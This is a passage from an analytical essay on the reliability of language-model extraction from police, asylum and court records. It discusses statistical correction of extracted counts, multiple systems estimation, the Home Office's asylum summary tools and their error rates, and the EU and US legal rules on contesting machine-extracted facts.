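| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4% to 26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3% to 10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1% to 4.0% |

A force that planned its drug services from the raw output would have expected two and a half times as many cases as the corrected figure suggests. The corrected intervals are wide relative to the estimates. For homelessness, for example, the upper bound is almost twice the lower bound.

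The intervals also don't account for mistakes by the single reviewer, who judged each segment against the model's label, or for the fact that the 250 segments were not a simple random sample. The model had labelled 131 of them as showing no mental ill health, and the reviewer found five of those labels wrong. But only 40 of the 131 had been chosen as free of all four indicators. The other 91 were included because the model had flagged a different problem, and people with one of these problems are more likely to have another. The rate of five in 131 is therefore probably too high for segments not flagged for mental ill health in general. Applying it to the 2,101 logs without a flag adds about 80 cases, so the corrected 22.9% could be up to 2 or 3 points too high.

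Relins and Birks accept the corrected totals as rough measurements but warn against relying on the label for any single log. The correction implies that about 230 of the 380 logs flagged for substance misuse had no real evidence of it, but doesn't show which ones.

The police control room's own flags for mental ill health could not replace human review. The model found no evidence of mental ill health in 121 of the 358 flagged logs, and it found strong evidence in another 220 logs that had no flag. Some flags may have been based on information outside the log, and busy operators probably did not add others.

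### A million police stops

Large samples of records reviewed by people already exist in some places, usually because of a lawsuit. Police in one large US city recorded 1,010,099 pedestrian stops between 2012 and 2023, each with a short narrative meant to justify it. Under a settlement, lawyers for the plaintiffs read a random selection and judged whether each narrative showed the reasonable suspicion of a crime that the law requires. Abrams and Choi say in *Prose and Cons* that these audits covered fewer than 4% of the stops, but the 41,332 usable judgments come to 4.1%.

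After training on these judgments, GPT-4.1 agreed with the plaintiffs' lawyers on 90.1% of the stops held back for testing. Calling every stop legal would have scored about 80%, and GPT-5.2 with detailed instructions but no training scored 81.5%. Lawyers for the city coded 1,311 of the same stops and agreed with the plaintiffs' lawyers on 87.0% of them. Some of the model's apparent errors are therefore cases in which lawyers also disagree, though the two sides had opposing interests.

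The trained model then gave each of the million stops a probability of being legal. From these probabilities, Abrams and Choi estimated that stops of Black people were 1.0 percentage point (standard error 0.1) more likely to be illegal than stops of white people, after allowing for the officer, time and place.

They used the model's probabilities without correction because its errors on the test stops showed no significant relationship with race, sex or ethnicity. But the test set was a tenth of the coded stops, only about 4,100. By a rough calculation, the check had a margin of error of nearly 2 points for the difference between Black and white suspects, so it could have missed a bias as large as the gap itself.

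The lawyers' sample was big enough to support a better estimate. If the sampling rates are known, design-based supervised learning could combine the sample with the model's output. The margin of error for the same gap would then be roughly 0.6 points, compared with the 0.2 implied by the published standard error. A corrected gap near 1 point would still be distinguishable from zero, but the study's gap of 0.3 points between Hispanic and non-Hispanic suspects would not.

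Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the lawyers' view of what officers wrote. Abrams and Choi point out that officers' descriptions may make stops of Black men sound more justified, in which case the true gap is larger. Any method that relies on the narratives will also miss stops that have none.

### What the records never held

People can measure extraction errors by checking the model's output against the pages, but they need other evidence to detect events that no page mentions. If 3.75% of complaints allege sexual misconduct, that figure covers only the people who complained. It leaves out those who were too frightened to complain, and more accurate extraction would not add them.

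Multiple systems estimation uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many events are on none of them. Suppose a human rights group has a list of 600 people killed in a region, a church has a list of 500, and 200 names are on both. The group recorded 200 of the church's 500, or 40%. If it also recorded 40% of all the people killed, the total is 600 / 0.4 = 1,500. In general, the estimate is

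(names on list A × names on list B) / names on both

The two lists together name 900 different people, so about 600 deaths are on neither. The same arithmetic applies when two reviewers check the same table separately.

Both the estimate and the combined list depend on recognising the 200 shared names. If misspellings hide the matches for 40 of them, the team will find only 160, and the estimate will wrongly rise by 375 deaths to 600 × 500 / 160 = 1,875. The combined list will have 940 entries for 900 people, so even the cautious claim that the lists document at least 940 deaths will be false.

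Loose matching causes the opposite error. If the team finds all 200 true matches but also wrongly matches 40 pairs of records from different people, the estimate falls to 1,250.

Language models that misread surnames can cause both missed matches and false ones. The team should have people check a random sample of possible pairs, including pairs that the matching program rejected. If the check shows that the program finds 80% of the true matches and makes no false ones, dividing the 160 by 0.8 gives the correct 200. The margin of error around the 1,500 should then include the uncertainty in that 80%.

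### The assumptions, and the argument over them

HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* explains that the two-list method depends on four assumptions. The population must not change while the lists are being made, the matching must be perfect, everyone must have the same chance of being recorded, and being on one list must not change anyone's chance of being on the other.

The last two rarely hold for killings. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, explain that lists favour well-known victims and deaths in cities, in daylight and in front of witnesses. Suppose 2,000 people died, and half of the deaths were visible in this way. The first list records 50% of the visible deaths and 10% of the hidden ones, and the second records 40% and 10%. The lists will contain 600 and 500 names, as before, but share 210, which gives an estimate of about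 1,430 instead of 2,000. The lists look almost the same as in the first example, and an analyst could not tell the two cases apart from the lists alone.

HRDAG's *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* criticized a US government estimate of deaths during arrest. It argued that deaths noticed by the media were also more likely to reach official homicide records, and that some records may have had a common source. It concluded that the true number was probably much higher than the estimate. Estimates based on the overlap between lists can also be too high. For example, if families report a death to either the church or the state but avoid reporting it to both, the lists will share few names.

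With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of this dependence, for example by checking whether people on the third list appear on both of the first two more often than chance would predict. But they still have to assume something about the people on no list, such as that the first two lists are related in the same way for people missing from the third. They can't test that assumption with data from the lists. HRDAG goes too far when it writes that the two-list assumptions "no longer apply" with three or more. Matching still matters, because the analysis in HRDAG's *Computing Multiple Systems Estimation in R* starts with records that somebody has already linked.

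Two lists are sometimes enough for an estimate. HRDAG considers a two-list estimate appropriate for the Srebrenica massacre because the sources overlapped almost completely, which left little room for error.

A fair criticism of the method is that it replaces a list of names with a number that depends on untestable assumptions and is often imprecise. Lum, Price and colleagues (2010) estimated 5,832 killings in Casanare, Colombia, between 1998 and 2007, with an interval from 3,822 to 9,332, so a government that disputes the total can cite either end.

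HRDAG replies that raw counts depend on assumptions too. Someone who treats a list as the total assumes that it is complete. HRDAG's *Missing People in Casanare* (2013) found about 1,500 people reported missing between 1986 and 2007 and estimated the total at 2,553. Someone who uses a list to show a trend assumes that it records the same share of events each year. If 1,000 people die every year, but a new office in the region raises the share recorded from 50% to 70%, the count will rise from 500 to 700.

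For comparisons and trends, HRDAG has the better argument, because the assumption behind a raw count is usually less believable than those behind an estimate. An estimate can also quantify uncertainty that a count leaves out. *Killings of social movement leaders in Colombia* (Rozo Ángel and Ball, 2019) estimated that 284 leaders were killed in 2018 and gave a probability of 0.79 that killings had increased. For a claim about the minimum number of killings, a carefully matched list of names is stronger evidence than any estimate, and each name can be checked.

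HRDAG also compares California police files with state databases to extrapolate how many incidents went unreported. If extraction errors cause one match in ten to be missed, that alone will make a two-list estimate 11% too high. Dependence between the lists probably makes the estimate too low, since both sources rely largely on what agencies choose to report. The two errors could cancel out, but measuring the first requires an audit of the matching, and the lists alone don't contain enough information to measure the second.

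## Extracted facts in official decisions

An official deciding one person's case needs to know whether the entries in that person's record are correct, because an error there may change the outcome however accurate the rest of the table is. Statisticians, by contrast, can correct a total without knowing which entries are wrong. How much proof an entry needs depends on what the official will do with it.

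| Use of the entry | Example | Proof of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lead to investigate | A detective's name sends a lawyer to an old file | Recall measured on a sample that includes discarded pages |
| Basis for a decision | An official reads a summary before refusing an asylum claim | A check of that person's entries against the full record, and a chance for the person to respond |
| Evidence in a proceeding | A prosecutor relies on a statement that a model drafted | The original recording or document, and someone who can answer questions about the method |

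A fairly high error rate is acceptable when extracted facts serve only as leads, because whoever follows one up should check the original page first. But if the summary of an asylum applicant's interview omits a death threat, there may be no such check, and the accuracy of other people's summaries does not help that applicant.

In court, a party should normally use an extracted entry to find the source document, then submit that document as evidence. The table of extracted entries itself becomes evidence only when a party wants to prove a pattern across many files, as statisticians did with Guatemala's police archive. The other side then needs the sampling method, the error rates and access to the pages.

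A lead can also become the basis for a decision without anyone checking it. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, cite a 2025 decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters from a football match. Some of the police intelligence behind the ban was wrong. The chief constable of West Midlands Police wrote that an incorrect result about a West Ham match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, though the force had believed it came from Google. The police should have confirmed a search result from either tool with a second source before relying on it.

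### The Home Office pilot

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses two language model tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses applicants' interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search uses government notes about conditions in the applicant's country to answer officials' questions.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the summaries in two offices, chosen because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 officials used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both periods, the officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

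Officials who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% reduction. That implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. Specialists had read every summary before officials saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

Only 26 officials answered the survey after the first phase. The published percentages correspond to 20 who said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, 17 who would continue using it, and 11 who thought it contained the right amount of information. Six were not fully confident in it. The designers left transcript references out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said they saved little time as a result.

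The Home Office concluded that the tool had no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. That finding is weak, partly because the specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so the pilot didn't test what happens when officials receive them. The Home Office also measured quality with Calibre, its own quality assurance system, on a sample of decisions whose size it didn't publish.

The borders inspectorate's *An inspection of asylum casework*, which covers June to December 2025, gives reason to doubt those quality scores. Senior caseworkers rechecked specialists' assessments of decisions and found only 38% of the assessments satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The figure was even lower for the previous year, which included the pilot. A real change in quality could easily have gone unnoticed with assessments this unreliable.

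The pilot also didn't measure whether officials read the transcript as thoroughly when they had a summary. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the 23 minutes saved are time spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces that reading. A more innocent explanation is that officials often return to a case they already know, and a summary can spare them a second reading. Timing logs can't distinguish these explanations, but a test of what officials remembered from the transcript could.

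None of the 11 officials interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions. People may not notice their own automation bias, so this is weak evidence that the summary had no influence. The pilot was too small to show whether the tool worked equally well for applicants of different nationalities. The Home Office says it completed an equality assessment, but according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, it refused to give the campaign group Foxglove a copy.

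### What happened after the rollout

All asylum decision-makers got the policy search tool in July 2025 and the summaries on 27 April 2026. The next day a minister, Alex Norris, answered a question about how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching officials. He said that the tool can't decide a claim, that officials must read all the evidence, and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). He didn't mention any equivalent of the pilot's check on every summary.

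Between April and July 2026, specialists checked 203 of the summaries, and 45 (22%) failed. They reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of those failed, or 15% of the original 203. The campaign group Open Rights Group concludes in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the error rate is higher than in the pilot.

That conclusion may be right, but the two figures are based on different standards. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. According to a disclosure that Illingworth quotes, a summary now fails if it is not useful as an overview of the case or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. The specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not fail it. A summary that reads well but omits a beating could pass, so the 15% probably understates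 the share with serious omissions.

Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of the summaries. That does not weaken the estimate. If the 203 were a random sample, they are enough to estimate that between about 10% and 20% of summaries fail both reviews, however many the tool produced. The small share matters because checking is also supposed to protect applicants. The group estimates that the Home Office handled 70,000 cases in those months. If each had a summary and 15% were unfit for use, about 10,000 bad summaries would have reached officials without a specialist seeing them. Officials can report problems to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

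The policy search tool is checked even less. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that testing of the tool had ended. The article also cites Open Rights Group's figures that monthly asylum decisions fell by about 42% from the same period in 2025 and the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. These figures undermine any claim that the tools have visibly sped up the system, but they don't show that the tools slowed it down, since staffing and the mix of cases also changed the workload.

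### The government's defence

In October 2026 the Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). It also said it regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. In an earlier answer published by Parallel Parliament, Norris said that a Cabinet Office evaluation team had reviewed and agreed the methods used in the pilots.

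This is a good defence if officials read every transcript closely, because they would see the beating that the summary left out. But 84% of the decision-makers who answered the inspectorate's survey thought senior managers put quantity ahead of quality, and officials typically left the job after about 11 months. An inexperienced official with a target to meet has a strong incentive to rely on the summary.

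The summaries are also a poor way to find passages in the transcript. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, the lawyers object that officials cannot cross-reference a summary with the transcript. They argue that both tools write new text which can "filter out" crucial information, whereas an index would only organise the original. Alsherif and Deen write in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that caseworkers don't have to check the output against the source. This is compatible with a rule that officials must read everything, since they can read a transcript without comparing it line by line with a summary.

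Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. The Home Office has no plans for an audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage. That reason is weaker for a tool available to every asylum caseworker than it would be for a pilot. The borders inspector has asked the group for more information but hasn't confirmed an inspection.

### Information about the applicant's country

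Asylum officials also need facts about the country an applicant fled, and an error in a shared country note could affect many claims. The Austrian Red Cross's research centre, ACCORD, collects this information. *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*, a report by the master's students Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, describes how ACCORD uses a version of ChatGPT to draft short summaries in English and German for its public database. Staff check each summary and have corrected invented details. The students don't give an error rate.

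The Home Office's evidence on its policy search tool consists mostly of users' impressions. Of 39 officials who answered a survey, about 31 were confident that the tool's answers accurately represented the notes and two were not. Nobody published a comparison of the answers with the notes.

Some recent decisions have relied on sources that don't exist. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* reports on a Moroccan woman who said she had fled forced child marriage and years of violence. The Home Office refused her claim, citing a July 2021 country note that apparently never existed. The judge raised the possibility that AI had produced the note, but the report doesn't connect it to the policy search tool. In *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, Mach (2026) reports a similar Canadian case, in which a court found that the false citation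 undermined a decision to take away a man's refugee status.

A program can catch this kind of error by checking that every cited document exists, but a person, or a much better program, has to establish whether a real note supports the sentence that cites it. Applicants face the same scrutiny when they use these tools. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) discusses a UK tribunal decision on how much weight to give a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated.

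### From a police interview to a charge

Police in England and Wales have begun testing language models that transcribe interviews, draft witness statements and summarise evidence. Calder and colleagues identify 15 such tasks and 17 risks, with 42 examples of how an error could affect a case. Most of the examples are predictions, but one comes from Hertfordshire Constabulary's trial of a tool called ADA.

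ADA turned witness interviews into formal statements. One statement included the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", though nobody had described the woman in the interview. If the suspect does have brown hair and is of average height, the invented sentence makes a weak identification look stronger. A prosecutor deciding whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction might then bring a charge that the real interview would not support.

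The error can do damage even if an officer notices the sentence and deletes it. Calder and colleagues say the earlier version should go on the schedule of unused material, the prosecution's list of material it doesn't rely on. The defence could then use the draft to suggest that the witness had changed her account, and a truthful witness would lose credibility because of something the model wrote. Deleting the draft would be worse, because the defence could no longer see what the model had invented. It would be better to keep the recording of the interview, which shows what the witness said.

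Keeping every version also takes work. In the Hertfordshire trial, disclosing all of them added to the workload of police disclosure officers and prosecutors, in a system that already has a record backlog of cases.

Omissions could stop a sound case from going ahead. A model's safeguards might remove swearing from a statement, even though the exact words can help establish an offence. The model might also misunderstand local slang for drugs, or the speech of someone with learning difficulties. Polishing several officers' statements could make them nearly identical, which would let the defence suggest that the officers had colluded.

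A trial won't catch all these errors, because many defendants plead guilty. The police summarise the case before the charging decision, and if the defendant pleads guilty, that summary forms the basis of the prosecution. A defence lawyer who sees an apparently strong statement may advise a guilty plea, and then nobody will cross-examine the witness. More than 90% of criminal cases end in magistrates' courts, where the same people rule on whether evidence is admissible and decide guilt. Even if they exclude a statement because a model altered it, they will already have read it.

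Errors could also affect someone after conviction. Calder and colleagues consider models that fill in risk assessment forms. A false entry about a past breach of a court order could raise the risk score and contribute to a prison sentence. Prison staff may reuse a probation assessment when they choose a prisoner's security category, and later parole decisions also depend on a risk assessment. This sequence is plausible, but it is not a documented case of a model misreading parole records.

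Calder and colleagues also point out that people leave things out of statements even when they don't use AI. Some searches would never happen without AI. If officers have too much video to watch, a model that finds some of the frames showing a person on a bicycle is better than no search, provided that nobody treats the model's failure to flag a frame as proof that the person wasn't in it.

### Is extraction only "preparatory" under the EU AI Act?

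The EU's AI Act doesn't bind the Home Office, but an asylum office in France or Germany that used a similar tool would have to determine whether the Act treats the tool as high-risk. Annex III lists the relevant uses.

| Area | Uses on the list that could involve extraction |
|---|---|
| Policing | Evaluating the reliability of evidence; profiling people during an investigation |
| Migration | Helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of evidence |
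| Justice | Helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts |

A tool that summarizes asylum cases closely fits the migration entry, but a police tool that only indexes names may fall outside the policing entry.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions. The two relevant here are that it performs a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task for an assessment on the list. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market.

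The argument that extraction qualifies runs as follows:

1. Extraction turns documents into structured data, which is a narrow or preparatory task.
2. An official can read the originals and makes the decision.
3. Extraction therefore doesn't materially influence the outcome.
4. So it isn't high-risk.

Recital 53 of the Act supports the first step. It gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and lists indexing, searching and text processing among preparatory tasks.

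The third step doesn't follow from the second. Suppose an applicant mentions near the end of a long interview that police beat him, and the summary leaves this out. An official who reads the summary first may form a view of the claim and then skim the last ten pages of the transcript. The model would have influenced what the official noticed without making any decision. Recital 53 also describes preparatory tasks as having very little potential impact on the assessment that follows, but an omission like this could affect that assessment greatly.

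An office could test whether the tool materially influences outcomes by giving officials the same practice cases with full transcripts, but with a planted omission in some of the summaries. If the omissions change the decisions, the tool has a material influence. Without such a test, the exemption is hard to justify for a summary that officials read first. It is much easier to justify for an index that links every name and date to its page and leaves the official to read the record. But a field that rates an applicant's credibility assesses the reliability of evidence, which Annex III expressly covers.

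Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. A summary without page references would make this oversight difficult.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III. An applicant therefore can't assume that the duties already bind an asylum office.

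### Facts and assessments in police data

A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, already covers personal data that police and prosecutors handle. Article 7 requires member states to ensure that authorities distinguish, as far as possible, between data based on facts and data based on personal assessments. Article 6 requires a similar distinction between data about suspects, convicted people, victims and others, such as witnesses. The UK has kept the duty to separate facts from assessments in its Data Protection Act 2018.

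The phrase "as far as possible" gives authorities some leeway, but a table that records Price's choice of a photograph as "identified the culprit" plainly violates the principle. Recital 30 of the directive adds that the accuracy requirement for a witness statement covers whether the person made it, not whether it is true.

Article 7 also requires an authority that sends data to another to check the data's quality as far as practicable and to include, as far as possible, the information the recipient needs to judge its accuracy, completeness and reliability. For an extracted entry, that should include the page it came from and the error rate for that field. If the sender discovers that it sent incorrect data, it must notify the recipient without delay.

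### Machine output in American courts

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

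Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them. It would exempt simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule isn't in force yet, and under the usual timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

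Even then, the rule might not cover every extracted fact. A plain list of officers might fall outside it, because copying a name from a page doesn't take expertise. A program's conclusion that "Det. Jones" and "T. Jones" are the same man looks more like an expert opinion. Rule 1006 already lets a party use a summary to prove the contents of a large set of admissible documents, but the party must make the originals available to the other side. For a table built from case files, access to the originals may be more useful than an argument about the model, because the other side can check for false or missing entries.

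These rules don't apply when a prosecutor decides what to charge, and most of them don't apply to grand juries or sentencing. Asylum decisions and state parole boards have their own procedures. An extracted fact can therefore affect someone's liberty without having to meet the standard Rule 707 would set for a trial.

### How a person can contest an entry

The person affected can't challenge an extracted fact without knowing that a model was involved. Illingworth quotes Turley, who wrote in August 2026 that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used" in considering their claims. Applicants can correct the record of an interview but can't see the summary of it. A refusal letter might reveal a false fact, but an omission is harder to detect. If the letter doesn't mention a beating the applicant described, the applicant can't tell whether the official considered it unimportant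 or never noticed it.

Under the AI Act, people would have a right to know when a high-risk system listed in Annex III helps to make a decision about them, with separate rules for police. They could also ask for an explanation of the system's role if the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect. Neither right applies if the tool is exempt because its task is preparatory. The provider decides, at least at first, whether the tool is exempt, and therefore whether applicants learn that it exists.

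The person also needs the source page. If Paul Mercer, the employer whom the model called a detective, finds himself in a police database, the page will quickly show the mistake. An asylum applicant needs the whole summary beside the transcript, since no single page shows what the summary leaves out. In a criminal file, the page may identify an informant or a frightened witness. The authority could then black out the identifying details or let a judge compare the entry with the full page.

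The authority should also say which model and version it uses, since an error rate applies only to the ones tested. It is unclear which model the Home Office uses. Open Rights Group identifies it as GPT-4o, Bot Mutiny's account of the WIRED article refers to OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4, and Illingworth found no published government document that names it. The Home Office has also refused to publish the instructions it gives the model.

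The applicant's lawyer should also receive the measured error rate for similar cases, with omissions counted separately. A high rate would give the lawyer a good reason to ask for a full comparison of the summary with the transcript. The average over all interviews may understate the error rate for applicants who spoke through an interpreter. Outsiders have had difficulty getting such details. The ICO, the UK's information regulator, ruled in June that the Home Office could withhold information someone had requested about the pilot evaluation (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

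Someone must have the power to correct the entry and reconsider any decision that relied on it. It would be much better to let the applicant check the summary before the decision, as already happens with the interview record. This would take staff time and might use up some of the 23 minutes saved. But the applicant is most likely to notice that the beating is missing, and the official can check the correction against the transcript. If the authority has already sent the entry elsewhere, it must send the correction to every recipient. Otherwise, one police force could correct Mercer's entry while another's files still list him as a detective.
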